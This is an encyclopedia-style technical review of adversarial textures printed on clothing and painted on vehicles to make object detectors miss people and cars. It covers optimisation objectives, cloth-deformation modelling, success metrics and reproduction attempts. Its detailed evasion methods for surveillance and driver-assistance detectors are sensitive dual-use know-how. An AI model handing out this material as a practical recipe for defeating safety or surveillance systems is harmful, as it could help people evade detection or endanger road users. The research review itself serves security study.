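# Natural-looking adversarial textures for clothing and vehicles

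## How patterns fool object detectors and how success is measured

An adversarial texture is a pattern that covers most of an object's surface and makes an object detector miss or mislabel the object. An object detector is a model, today almost always a neural network, that draws labelled boxes, each with a confidence score, around the objects in an image. Surveillance cameras, drones and driver-assistance systems use detectors to find people and vehicles. Since 2019, researchers have printed adversarial textures on shirts, trousers and dresses, and have applied them to simulated cars, model cars and full-size cars, mostly to find out how easily someone could deliberately defeat these systems.

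Adversarial textures grew out of the adversarial patch, a single optimised image that covers a limited area of an object, such as the chest of a T-shirt. A patch works mainly when it faces the camera, whereas a texture has to work from many sides. Early examples of both were garish, and researchers have since often tried to get the same effect with patterns that people would accept as ordinary clothing or paint.

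### Many candidate boxes for each object

A detector scores a large set of candidate boxes, almost all of which contain nothing of interest. Many early attacks targeted YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, which produces boxes, scores and labels together in a single pass through the network. As Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé explain in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), YOLOv2 reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the input, with five candidates in every cell. Each candidate consists of the position of the box's centre, its width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box holds any object) and a score for each class. An image of 640 by 640 pixels therefore gives 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidates.

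In Faster R-CNN, the usual example of a two-stage detector, a first network scores the candidates only for objectness, the likelihood that they contain any object, and passes on the promising ones, called region proposals. A second network then labels each proposal and adjusts its corners.

In both designs, the detector produces many overlapping candidate boxes for a single person. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the lower-confidence boxes that overlap it, so that each person appears only once in the output.

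Non-maximum suppression is a large part of what makes detectors hard to fool. Suppose three candidates overlap a person, with confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.71, and the system reports anything above 0.5. If a pattern lowers only the first to 0.10, the person is still detected, because non-maximum suppression now keeps the second. The pattern has to push all three below 0.5 to hide the person. In practice there are far more candidates, hundreds or thousands per object according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019). By contrast, someone attacking an image classifier has to change only one output, the label for the whole picture.

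### Expectation over transformation

An attacker can find a pattern with the same method that engineers use to train the network, except that the attack adjusts the pattern's pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. To choose the adjustments, the attacker works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each pixel would raise or lower the score.

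A pattern that someone optimises on one fixed image tends to stop working once the camera moves a little. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising the average effect over many random views, lightings and distortions, a method they named expectation over transformation (EoT). Their target was an image classifier, and their objective was

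$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original surface pattern and $x'$ the altered one. The transformation $t$, drawn at random from a chosen range $T$, turns a pattern into an image with a particular pose, distance and lighting. $P(y\mid\cdot)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label $y$, $d$ is the visible colour difference from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. The average $\mathbb{E}$ cannot be computed exactly, so each step estimates it from a batch of 40 views, at least eight of them new.

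For a solid object, $t$ includes 3D rendering. Athalye and colleagues used the fact that a simple renderer computes $Mx+b$ once the pose and lighting are fixed, where the matrix $M$ maps pixels of the pattern to pixels of the image and $b$ is the background. Gradients are easy to compute through this expression.

Athalye and colleagues' best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle with a pattern optimised to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82%, something else wrong in 16% and a turtle in 2%. A baseball optimised to pass as an espresso was less successful, with 59% of photographs labelled espresso, 31% something else wrong and 10% baseball. Athalye and colleagues generally had to alter the surface more to make a pattern work across a wider range of transformations, which is probably one reason why patterns meant to work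 from every side are so hard to keep inconspicuous.

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) extended EoT from classifiers to detectors, using printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN misclassified as other objects. The attack targeted the labels of all the region proposals at once. Because pruning the proposals has no usable gradient, each round of the attack ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and optimised against the second stage.

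### The cardboard patch

People vary in appearance more than stop signs do, which makes it harder to design a patch that hides them from a detector. In 2019, Thys and colleagues tried this with a patch about 40 cm square, printed on cardboard, that a person holds in front of the body. They ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current patch at a fixed position in every box the detector found, and measured how strongly the detector still responded. Then they changed the patch to weaken the response, and repeated the process. Before each pasting, they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaled it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast.

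"Fooling automated surveillance cameras: adversarial patches to attack person detection" compares three targets for the optimisation. Lowering the objectness score worked best: at the detector's working threshold, YOLOv2 still found 26.46% of the people it had found without a patch. Lowering only the "person" score left 77.58%, and lowering the product of the two left 39.31%. A patch of random noise left 87.14%. When the target included the "person" score, the optimisation tended to drift towards another class. One patch looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

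These percentages come from patches digitally pasted into photographs. For the printed cardboard, Thys and colleagues provide video footage and their judgement that it works quite well if the person holds it in the right position.

### The general objective

Most later attacks minimise some version of the same expression:

$$\min_{\tau}\;\mathbb{E}_{I,\theta}\big[\,\ell\big(D(R_\theta(I,\tau))\big)\big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(\tau)+\beta\,\mathrm{NPS}(\tau)$$

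Here $\tau$ is the texture or patch, an array of pixel colours. $I$ is a background photograph, and $\theta$ is a random set of conditions such as viewpoint, lighting, blur and, for clothes, wrinkles. $R_\theta$ renders the patterned object into the photograph under those conditions. The detector $D$ returns scores for all candidates, and $\ell$ reduces those scores to one number that is high while the object remains detectable. $\mathrm{TV}$ and $\mathrm{NPS}$ are penalties on the pattern, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Each round of the attack draws a batch of photographs and conditions, renders them, runs the detector, computes $\ell$ and the penalties, and shifts every pixel of $\tau$ slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

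The choice of $\ell$ varies. Thys and colleagues used the highest objectness score in the image. When the optimisation lowers that score, another candidate's becomes the highest, so over many rounds all the scores fall. Wu and colleagues added up $\max\{s_i+1,0\}^2$ over all candidates $i$, where a positive score $s_i$ means "object present". A candidate at −1 or below adds nothing, one at 0 adds 1 and one at 2 adds 9, so the optimisation mainly lowers the scores of candidates that could still lead to the person being detected. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) lowered the confidence of the box that best fits the person.

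Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In its simpler form it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\tau)=\sum_{p\sim q}\lvert \tau_p-\tau_q\rvert$$

where the sum runs over every pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ that sit side by side or one directly above the other. Plain cloth scores zero and a pixel-sized checkerboard scores very high. The penalty steers the optimisation away from fine noise, which a printer or a distant camera would blur away in any case.

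The non-printability score (NPS) adds up, over all pixels, the distance between the pixel's colour and the nearest colour that a printer can produce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found the term awkward to weight and optimise, so they replaced it with a fitted formula that predicts how each screen colour will look in print, and applied the formula during rendering. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, still included a printability term when training patches against current detectors, along with a suppression term, total variation and random rotations of up to 20 degrees.

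### UV maps and access to the detector

To place a flat patch in an image, an attacker only has to paste, rotate and scale it. A texture wraps around a body or a car, so the attacker usually needs a 3D model with a UV map, a flat image that gives the colour of each point on the model's surface. Optimising the map's pixels requires a differentiable renderer, a program that turns the textured model into an image and calculates how to change each texture pixel to alter that image. For clothing, the map can be laid out as the flat pieces a tailor would cut. Hu and colleagues did this in 2023, then printed the pieces on fabric and had them sewn together.

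*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of this approach for vehicles. The approach needs exact geometry, camera settings and lighting, and normally only a simulator supplies all of them. The resulting texture can therefore work better in simulation than on real streets.

The gradient calculations described so far assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the detector's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. In that case, attackers commonly optimise a pattern against a detector they do have and hope that the pattern also works on the target. A pattern's effect on a detector it was not optimised against is called transfer. Some attackers optimise against several detectors at once to make transfer more likely.

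### Average precision, and the need for a control

One of the two main ways researchers score these attacks is by the detector's average precision (AP), the standard measure of its accuracy. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more objects but usually reports more false boxes. AP summarises this trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. A lower AP means a stronger attack.

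AP figures from different papers are often not comparable. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as ground truth in its digital tests, so the AP without an attack is 1.000 by construction. Wu and colleagues report an AP of 63.6 (out of 100) for the same detector, YOLOv2, with no patch.

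Their digital tests also show how much merely covering part of a person can lower a detector's AP. The patch they optimised against YOLOv2 cut that detector's AP from 63.6 to 10.7, but a plain grey patch already cut it to 48.0. The same YOLOv2 patch transferred well to a version of Faster R-CNN, cutting its AP from 82.2 to 21.5, compared with 50.0 for grey. A patch optimised against another version of Faster R-CNN cut the newer YOLOv3's AP from 81.6 to 57.6, but grey alone cut it to 65.6, about two thirds of that drop. Thys and colleagues, however, found that their YOLOv2 patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, so transfer has to be measured case by case.

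Tests of adversarial patterns also need a control. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests on thermal images, ordinary clothing hid the person in 4.65% of cases, a random pattern in 38.19% and the optimised pattern in 86.38%.

### Attack success rate and the choice of thresholds

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the detector fails to find the target. By the usual definition, the detector has found a person if at least one "person" box exceeds both a set confidence and a set intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones.

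Suppose a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, an area of 20,000. The detector draws a box around only the torso, 100 wide and 80 high, and labels it "person" with a confidence of 0.9. The overlap is 8,000 and the combined area is 20,000, so the IoU is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, this box does not count as a detection and the attack is recorded as a success, but with a threshold of 0.1, the same box counts and the attack is recorded as a failure. An oversized box can have the same effect, since a box of 200 by 300 pixels around the whole person has an IoU of 0.33.

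Hu and colleagues compared their 2023 clothing texture, AdvCaT, with the 2022 AdvTexture on rendered images. In *VFACamou* (2026), Yan, Liu and colleagues retested AdvTexture with more varied poses. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent against Faster R-CNN, all from simulation with a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Texture and test | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
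| AdvTexture, in Hu and colleagues (2023) | 1.44 | 21.73 | 87.05 | 99.98 |
| AdvCaT, in the same test | 95.18 | 99.21 | 99.40 | 99.52 |
| AdvTexture, in Yan and colleagues | 8.12 | 12.08 | 37.22 | 62.20 |

AdvTexture appears to work perfectly in the first test at the customary threshold of 0.5, but at 0.01 it hides almost nobody, because the detector still draws boxes on parts of the person. The 0.5 threshold comes from work on photographs of crowds, where a high threshold keeps one person's box from counting as a neighbour's. Low thresholds are a better test of hiding a single person from a surveillance camera, since a box around the torso reveals the person as well as a perfect box does. Hu and colleagues chose 0.1 because a threshold of 0.01 also counts stray boxes as detections.

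Papers still differ on the confidence and IoU thresholds. The thermal-image study counts only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7 and an IoU above 0.5, and both thresholds favour the attacker. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) uses 0.3 and 0.1, which is much stricter on the attacker. It also scores whole videos, both by the average share of frames in which the detector fails and by the share of videos in which it fails in every frame. If the detector misses a person in 95 frames out of 100, the video scores 95% on the first measure but counts as a failed attack on the second. Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided picking one confidence threshold by averaging the ASR over nine, from 0.1 to 0.9.

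A single failure rate also doesn't distinguish a missing box from a misplaced one. Liang and colleagues report the two separately, and they count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch, which excludes failures caused just by covering part of the person. The recent detector YOLO11s failed on 78.3% of the images, nearly always by producing no box. Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that writes box coordinates as text in response to a written prompt, produced a box every time but failed on 20.1% of images at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and on 95.6% at 0.9. All the patches were added digitally, so these rates don't measure how well printed patches work.

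### Three meanings of "natural-looking"

Claims about appearance are less rigorous than claims about detection. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 48 physical attacks, including 20 that their inventors present as natural or stealthy. For 11 of those 20, no experiment supported the claim. The word "natural" also covers at least three different properties.

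One way a pattern can look natural is by resembling an ordinary product. AdvCaT imitates the camouflage print of shop-bought clothes, and Hu and colleagues had people rate pictures of T-shirts from "not natural at all" to "very natural". For altered traffic signs, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a survey that asked 121 people whether each image was likely to appear in daily life. Its signs did well partly because they included things like pandas, which made them resemble street art.

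Another way to make a pattern look natural is to blend it into the surroundings. Yan and colleagues penalise colours that stray from military palettes such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. Fang and colleagues restyle a vehicle to match either the area right around it or something typical of the scene, such as blue sky for an aircraft.

The third meaning is that people do not notice the object. A sign with a panda on it may be plausible and still attract attention, and a high-visibility jacket is an ordinary product made to be noticed. Whether people notice an object also depends on the setting, so forest camouflage stands out in an office. Fang and colleagues combine the second and third meanings by defining stealthiness as fitting the scene and not attracting attention.

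Li and colleagues came closest to measuring attention. They showed 126 people simulated images of cars, tracked their eyes for 2.5 seconds per image and then asked them to rate its naturalness from 1 to 5. The best-rated of five attacks averaged 2.77, against 3.93 for unaltered cars. Ratings were lower when people's gaze stayed on the vehicle, so noticing a pattern and finding it unnatural were related to some extent. One of the attacks had been designed to escape human attention, but they found no distinctive gaze pattern for it. The participants knew they were judging the images, so a passer-by with no reason to look might well notice less.

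## The first adversarial shirts and the problem of moving cloth, 2019–2020

Thys and colleagues' patch was on cardboard, which stays flat. A T-shirt stretches and wrinkles as its wearer moves, so the print is distorted differently in every frame. Xu and colleagues used Thys and colleagues' code to make a patch, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames.

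In autumn 2019, two groups released patterns designed for clothing. Xu and colleagues, at Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, made a T-shirt with a print on the front. Wu and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and Facebook AI, made pullovers, some covered entirely by the pattern. Both groups tried adding thin-plate splines (TPS) to the random transformations in the optimisation. These are smooth warps defined by moving a set of control points. Xu and colleagues found that TPS made their T-shirt much more effective, but Wu and colleagues found that it made their patterns worse.

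### Recording how a shirt moves

Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people moving in it to find out how cloth deforms. Camera-calibration software can locate the points where the squares meet, which formed an 8-by-16 grid on this shirt. Each point marks the same spot on the fabric in every frame, so comparing two frames shows how the cloth has moved at up to 128 places.

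The software sometimes misses a few points, which makes it unclear which point in one frame corresponds to which in another. To match them, Xu and colleagues first marked four corners of the shirt region by hand in both frames and used these to calculate a perspective transformation that lines up the two views. They then paired each point in one frame with its nearest neighbour in the other, dropping any pair that was too far apart.

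The matched points become the control points of a thin-plate spline, which fills in the movement of all the pixels between them. For a pixel at $p=(\phi,\psi)$, the displacement in one direction is

$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\lVert\hat p_i-p\rVert),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

where $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_n$ are the control points in the original frame. The three $a$ terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly, and the sum adds local bending. Horizontal and vertical displacements each have their own coefficients, which come from a system of linear equations:

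$$\begin{bmatrix}K&P\\P^{T}&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}c\\a\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\hat\Delta\\0\end{bmatrix}$$

Here $K_{ij}=U(\lVert\hat p_i-\hat p_j\rVert)$, row $i$ of $P$ is $(1,\hat\phi_i,\hat\psi_i)$, and $\hat\Delta$ lists the measured displacements of the control points. The upper equations make the warp move every control point exactly to its measured position. The lower equations keep the bending terms from duplicating the even movement that the $a$ terms describe. When all 128 points are matched, each direction has 131 unknowns.

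The thin plate spline is named by analogy with a thin metal plate. Of all the surfaces that pass through the given points, it bends the least. It suits the gentle distortion of a loosely hanging shirt, but describes a sharp fold that hides part of the print less well.

### From a flat pattern to a simulated video frame

Xu and colleagues fitted their quadratic formula for printed colours by printing 960 coloured cells on a T-shirt and photographing them with an iPhone X. The formula therefore covers the combined effect of the ink, the fabric and the phone's camera.

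They then put everything together in one expression for the simulated frame $x_i'$:

$$x_i'=t_{\text{env}}\Big(A+t\big(B-C+t_{\text{color}}(M_{c,i}\circ t_{\text{TPS}}(\delta+\mu v))\big)\Big)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Adding a little random noise $\mu v$, with $\mu=0.03$, to the pattern $\delta$ makes the optimisation smoother. The spline $t_{\text{TPS}}$ warps the result. The mask $M_{c,i}$ cuts it to the shirt region of frame $i$ (the symbol $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel), and $t_{\text{color}}$ applies the colour formula. $B$ is the part of the frame inside the box around the person, and subtracting $C$ blanks out the shirt to make room for the pattern. The transformation $t$ rescales this part by a factor between 0.5 and 2, blurs it, and varies its brightness and contrast. Finally, $A$ adds the background and $t_{\text{env}}$ adjusts the brightness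 of the whole frame.

For YOLOv2, the optimisation lowers the highest confidence among the "person" boxes that sufficiently overlap the wearer. It also includes the usual total-variation penalty against fine detail. Xu and colleagues' supplement compares three weights for this penalty. The lowest gave the best digital ASR, 82%, but only 51% on the printed shirt. The middle weight gave 74% digitally and 57% in print, and the highest gave 69% and 55%. Xu and colleagues suspect that a real camera doesn't capture the lowest weight's sharper pattern well. They chose the middle weight after seeing these results, so 57% is probably a slightly high estimate.

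### How well the T-shirt worked

Xu and colleagues recorded 40 videos of the checkerboard shirt, with 2,003 frames in all. They describe all 40 videos as training data, but a table in their supplement lists 30 for training and ten for the digital test. For the physical test, they printed the finished patterns on white T-shirts and filmed another 24 videos of two or three people walking together, one of them wearing the adversarial shirt.

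In the digital test, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and found the person in ordinary clothes. This avoids crediting the shirt for frames in which the detector would have failed anyway. The confidence threshold was 0.7, which makes evasion easier than a lower threshold would, but both detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing.

The table gives Xu and colleagues' ASRs in per cent. They tested each pattern on the detector it was optimised against. "New scenes" show places and people that are not in the training videos.

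| Detector and pattern | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | New scenes | Physical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, with TPS | 74 | 64 | 47 | 59 | 57 |
| YOLOv2, without TPS | 48 | 39 | 36 | 34 | 37 |
| YOLOv2, older patch | 24 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 18 |
| Faster R-CNN, with TPS | 61 | 50 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
| Faster R-CNN, without TPS | 34 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Faster R-CNN, older patch | 22 | 15 | 16 | 12 | 14 |

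The older patch is the one from Thys and colleagues' code, rerun on the new videos at the same size as the other patterns. In the physical test against YOLOv2, the T-shirt with TPS beat it by 39 percentage points. The T-shirt without TPS already beat it by 19 points, so that part of the gain must come from other changes, such as the colour formula, the wider range of transformations or the loss. TPS accounts for the other 20 points.

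The reported success rates changed between versions of the paper. VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt* gives those in the first preprint as up to 79% digitally and 63% physically, and some later papers still cite these numbers.

### Distance, posture and crowded places

Xu and colleagues ran further physical tests against YOLOv2 with five new people and two phones. The T-shirt worked well when the wearer was within 4 metres of the camera and turned no more than about 20 degrees away from it. Its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees because part of the print was out of sight. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

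They also filmed three postures from straight ahead, 1 to 2 metres away. The shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when the wearer crouched and 32% when the wearer sat, which hides more of the print. Covering a large part of the pattern with a hand could also make the attack fail. Cluttered backgrounds mattered less, with success rates of 73% in a busy office, 65% in a parking lot and 54% at a crossroads.

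The gain from TPS in these tests varied widely, from 26 points for crouching and 11 for running in place to 6 for sitting, 4 in the office and 3 at the crossroads. The large gain for crouching makes sense if TPS helps with bunched-up cloth. The small gains in the office and at the crossroads are harder to explain, and they suggest that the 20-point average depends a good deal on the conditions of the main test.

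### One pattern against two detectors

In the digital test, a T-shirt pattern optimised against either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN rarely fooled the other detector, with success rates of 10% in one direction and 13% in the other. The pattern made without TPS did about as well (11% and 13%), as did the older patch (10% both ways). Xu and colleagues report no figure for an ordinary print, so some of these successes may come simply from covering part of the person.

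If the attacker has access to both detectors, the obvious remedy is to optimise against the two together. The simplest way is to minimise the average of their losses, but then the optimisation may concentrate on the detector that is easier to fool. Xu and colleagues tried a min-max objective instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\lVert w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{N}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

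Here $\phi_i(\delta)$ is the average loss on detector $i$, which is high while the detector still finds the wearer. The weights $w_i$ cannot be negative and add up to 1. The inner maximisation puts more weight on whichever detector the pattern currently fools least, and the $\gamma$ term pulls the weights back towards equality. With two detectors, the best weight for the first works out as

$$w_1=\frac12+\frac{\phi_1-\phi_2}{2\gamma}$$

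cut off at 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues used $\gamma=1$, so if the losses are 0.8 and 0.4, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3. A very large $\gamma$ gives the plain average, and $\gamma=0$ puts all the weight on the more resistant detector.

In digital tests, the plain average gave a success rate of 60% against YOLOv2 but only 32% against Faster R-CNN. Min-max was much more balanced, at 53% and 47%, but still well short of the 74% and 61% that separate patterns achieved. Xu and colleagues give no success rates for a printed shirt with the combined pattern.

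### The Invisibility Cloak

Wu and colleagues used photographs instead of video, taking 10,000 images containing people from COCO, a large public collection. They pasted the current pattern over every person the detector found and updated it to lower the scores of the candidate boxes. Their loss, the squared hinge $\max\{s_i+1,0\}^2$, has a slope of $2(s_i+1)$ for scores above −1, so the optimisation pushes a candidate with a score of 2 down three times as hard as one with a score of 0. It acts on every candidate scoring above −1 at each step, whereas Xu and colleagues' loss acts only on the highest-scoring box.

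For two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, $s_i$ is the first stage's objectness score, which does not depend on the type of object. This may be why a pattern made to hide people also hid other things. When Wu and colleagues pasted it over television screens, the AP for that class fell from 75.4 to 12.4, while a plain grey patch lowered it only to 61.8. They suggest instead that the pattern hid other objects because people appear in photographs alongside most kinds of object.

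In the digital tests, the pattern optimised against YOLOv2 was the strongest overall. It cut YOLOv3's AP to 18.1, almost as low as the 17.8 from a pattern optimised against YOLOv3 itself. Against one version of Faster R-CNN, it did slightly better than the pattern optimised against that detector, with an AP of 21.5 compared with 23.5. Patterns optimised against Faster R-CNN transferred less well to YOLOv3.

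Optimising against several detectors did not help much here either. A pattern made against both YOLOv2 and that version of Faster R-CNN lowered their scores to 17.5 and 23.2, and was weaker against both than the pattern made against YOLOv2 alone.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether any busy picture would fool a detector. The YOLOv2 pattern looks a little like Georges Seurat's painting of a crowd on the island of La Grande Jatte, so they tried a crop of the painting. It did somewhat better than plain grey against YOLOv2 but slightly worse against Faster R-CNN. They also tested patches designed to fool image classifiers. Against another version of Faster R-CNN, these gave APs of 51.9 and 61.5, both worse for the attacker than the 45.9 for plain grey.

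Wu and colleagues took 630 photographs at 15 places, with people holding printed posters of different patterns at two heights and two distances. The clearest control was an upside-down poster of the YOLOv2 pattern. It had the same colours, shapes and area as the upright version but performed poorly. Covering the body or showing bright colours therefore can't explain most of the effect, and the detector must be responding to something more specific in the upright pattern.

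### Eight shirts at ten places

For the clothing test, Wu and colleagues printed eight shirts. Four carried the YOLOv2 pattern at two sizes, with and without mirrored copies that extended it over the whole garment. One carried a pattern optimised with TPS, and three carried patterns optimised or fine-tuned against more than one detector. They photographed every shirt at ten places, from the front and the back and at two distances. They took 360 pictures in total, including control photographs in which the person wore no adversarial pattern.

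An attack counted as a full success only if the detector drew no box for the wearer, and as a partial success if it drew a box over less than half of the person. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern fully succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 but worked poorly against other detectors. Wu and colleagues show the rates only as bars in a chart. Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, read the best bars for shirts as about 50% against YOLOv2 and 0% against both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. For the posters, the readings were 70%, 40% and 10%, in the same order.

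The University of Maryland team joked on its project web page, *Invisibility cloak* (2019), that the "stylish pullover" evades most common object detectors. At best, the printed garment evades only YOLOv2.

The shirts also help explain why Wu and colleagues found strong transfer in digital tests and Xu and colleagues found almost none. AP falls when the detector becomes less confident, draws a box in the wrong place or splits a person into several boxes, and Wu and colleagues saw many such fragments around their shirts. An attack counts as a full success only if every box disappears. Niederhut makes the same point about the two measures, and found no transfer from YOLOv2 to YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN with shirts of his own design. Success rates are more relevant than AP for someone who wants to go unnoticed.

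The smaller version of the YOLOv2 pattern did worse than the larger one. Mirroring the pattern over the whole shirt did not make it less effective, even though Wu and colleagues had not optimised it for that.

### An attempt to reproduce the shirts

In 2023, Niederhut tried to reproduce both designs. He took screenshots of the patterns from the published papers, had them printed on shirts, and filmed one person wearing each shirt from 2 metres away. Neither shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2, YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN in any frame.

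This is fairly weak evidence against the original results. The screenshots may have lost detail that the attack needs. The success rate of one of Niederhut's own patterns dropped from 89% to 7% when he shrank the test frames to a quarter of their width and height. His copy of Xu and colleagues' print measured 38 by 20 cm, apparently smaller than the original. He also used a confidence threshold of 0.4, while Xu and colleagues used 0.7. Average confidence for the copied T-shirt was 0.75, so at least a few frames might have counted as successes with a threshold of 0.7.

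However, the test set-up could detect a working attack, since a patch that Niederhut optimised from scratch succeeded in 43% of frames. The failed copies at least suggest that these patterns are fragile, and that someone who prints one from a published image shouldn't expect it to work.

### Why thin-plate splines helped one shirt and hurt the other

Xu and colleagues fitted their warps to the recorded movement of a T-shirt worn by people. Wu and colleagues used thin plate splines (TPS) to simulate random "crumpling", but don't give the number of control points or how far the points moved. For their tests, Xu and colleagues filmed people walking, while Wu and colleagues took still photographs.

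Wu and colleagues' TPS pattern did worse than their ordinary YOLOv2 pattern in digital tests, on posters and on shirts. The digital and poster results are weak evidence about cloth because those patterns were flat, and a pattern optimised for warped views will probably lose some strength when flat. The shirts are the relevant test, but there were only 40 photographs of each. With success rates around 50%, two equally good shirts could easily differ by 10 points by chance in samples that small. Xu and colleagues' result looks more reliable because TPS helped against both detectors and in all three settings, but they had only 24 test videos, and neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical.

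Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the warps made the optimisation harder. *DAP*, by Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), provides some support for this. They made patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that produces realistic images, and searched only among the pictures it could generate. When they added noise, rotation and simulated creases to the optimisation, the attack weakened, and the detector's AP rose from 13.21% to 21.53% in one setting and from 23.43% to 29.82% in another.

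However, Guesmi and colleagues had much better results when they adjusted the pixels directly, as both shirt teams did. They included random creases in the optimisation and tested the patch on images with simulated clothing deformations. The deformations raised the detector's AP only from 6.54% to 15.44%, compared with a rise from 10.02% to 69.20% for an earlier GAN-made patch. So random warps don't necessarily ruin a pattern when the attacker can change every pixel. However, the tests were digital. They also didn't include an otherwise identical patch optimised without creases, so they don't show how much the creases helped.

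Wu and colleagues may also have stopped too early for the harder problem. They made 400 passes through their photographs with an initial step size of 0.001, while Xu and colleagues made 5,000 passes through their much smaller set of frames with an initial step size of 0.01. The random crumpling may also have been too strong, or too unlike the creases in a worn shirt, so that withstanding distortions that never occurred made the pattern less effective. The published details don't distinguish between these explanations.

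Niederhut proposes that the area of the pattern matters more than the warps, and that TPS only seems to help because later attacks also used larger patterns. His evidence on area is good. The patch that succeeded in 43% of frames at 35 by 25 cm succeeded in only 22% at 25 by 19 cm. But area probably doesn't explain Xu and colleagues' 20-point gain, because their comparison shirt used the same method without the TPS step. Area could explain some of the differences between papers.

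Later work mostly favours modelling the deformation in some form. Hu and colleagues raised the physical success rate of their camouflage-style clothes from 19.27% to 85.94% by adding two kinds of deformation to the 3D model during optimisation, though they did not print a version with TPS alone. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, removing the cloth simulation weakened the attack more than removing any other component. TPS remains in use, and *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes it as an addition to expectation over transformation for clothes rendered on a 3D body.

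Xu and colleagues were therefore probably right that modelling moving cloth helps, and something about Wu and colleagues' random warps or their optimisation probably caused the poor result. Neither group compared recorded warps with random ones. A direct test would need three patterns of the same size, optimised against YOLOv2 with recorded warps, random warps and no warps, and the same people would have to wear each pattern on the same walk.

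## The first vehicle paint schemes, optimised in driving simulators, 2019–2020

Cars don't wrinkle, so paint schemes don't need the cloth modelling that the T-shirts did. In most other ways cars are harder. Repainting a real car for every step of an optimisation is impractical, and a pattern on one side can't be seen from the other. Detectors are also trained on many cars. In *CCA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020; a different group from the makers of AdvTexture) count 43,867 cars in COCO's training images but only 1,983 stop signs, and they think this variety makes car detectors harder to fool.

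A game engine can show the same car in any paint, from any position and in any light, without anyone repainting a real car. But the realistic simulators of 2019 produced only pictures, with no gradients, so an attacker could not calculate how a change of paint would change the detector's score. Attacks on stop signs had avoided this problem because a sign is flat, and a short formula describes how its picture stretches when seen from a new angle. Athalye and colleagues had obtained gradients for their turtle only by using a very simple renderer.

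### CAMOU and the clone network

Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019), in *CAMOU*, worked around the missing gradient by training a second neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. This "clone network" takes a camouflage pattern, a background scene and a vehicle, and predicts the score the detector would give the painted car. Gradients are easy to compute through the clone because it is an ordinary neural network. The simulator was built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, and the detectors were YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN.

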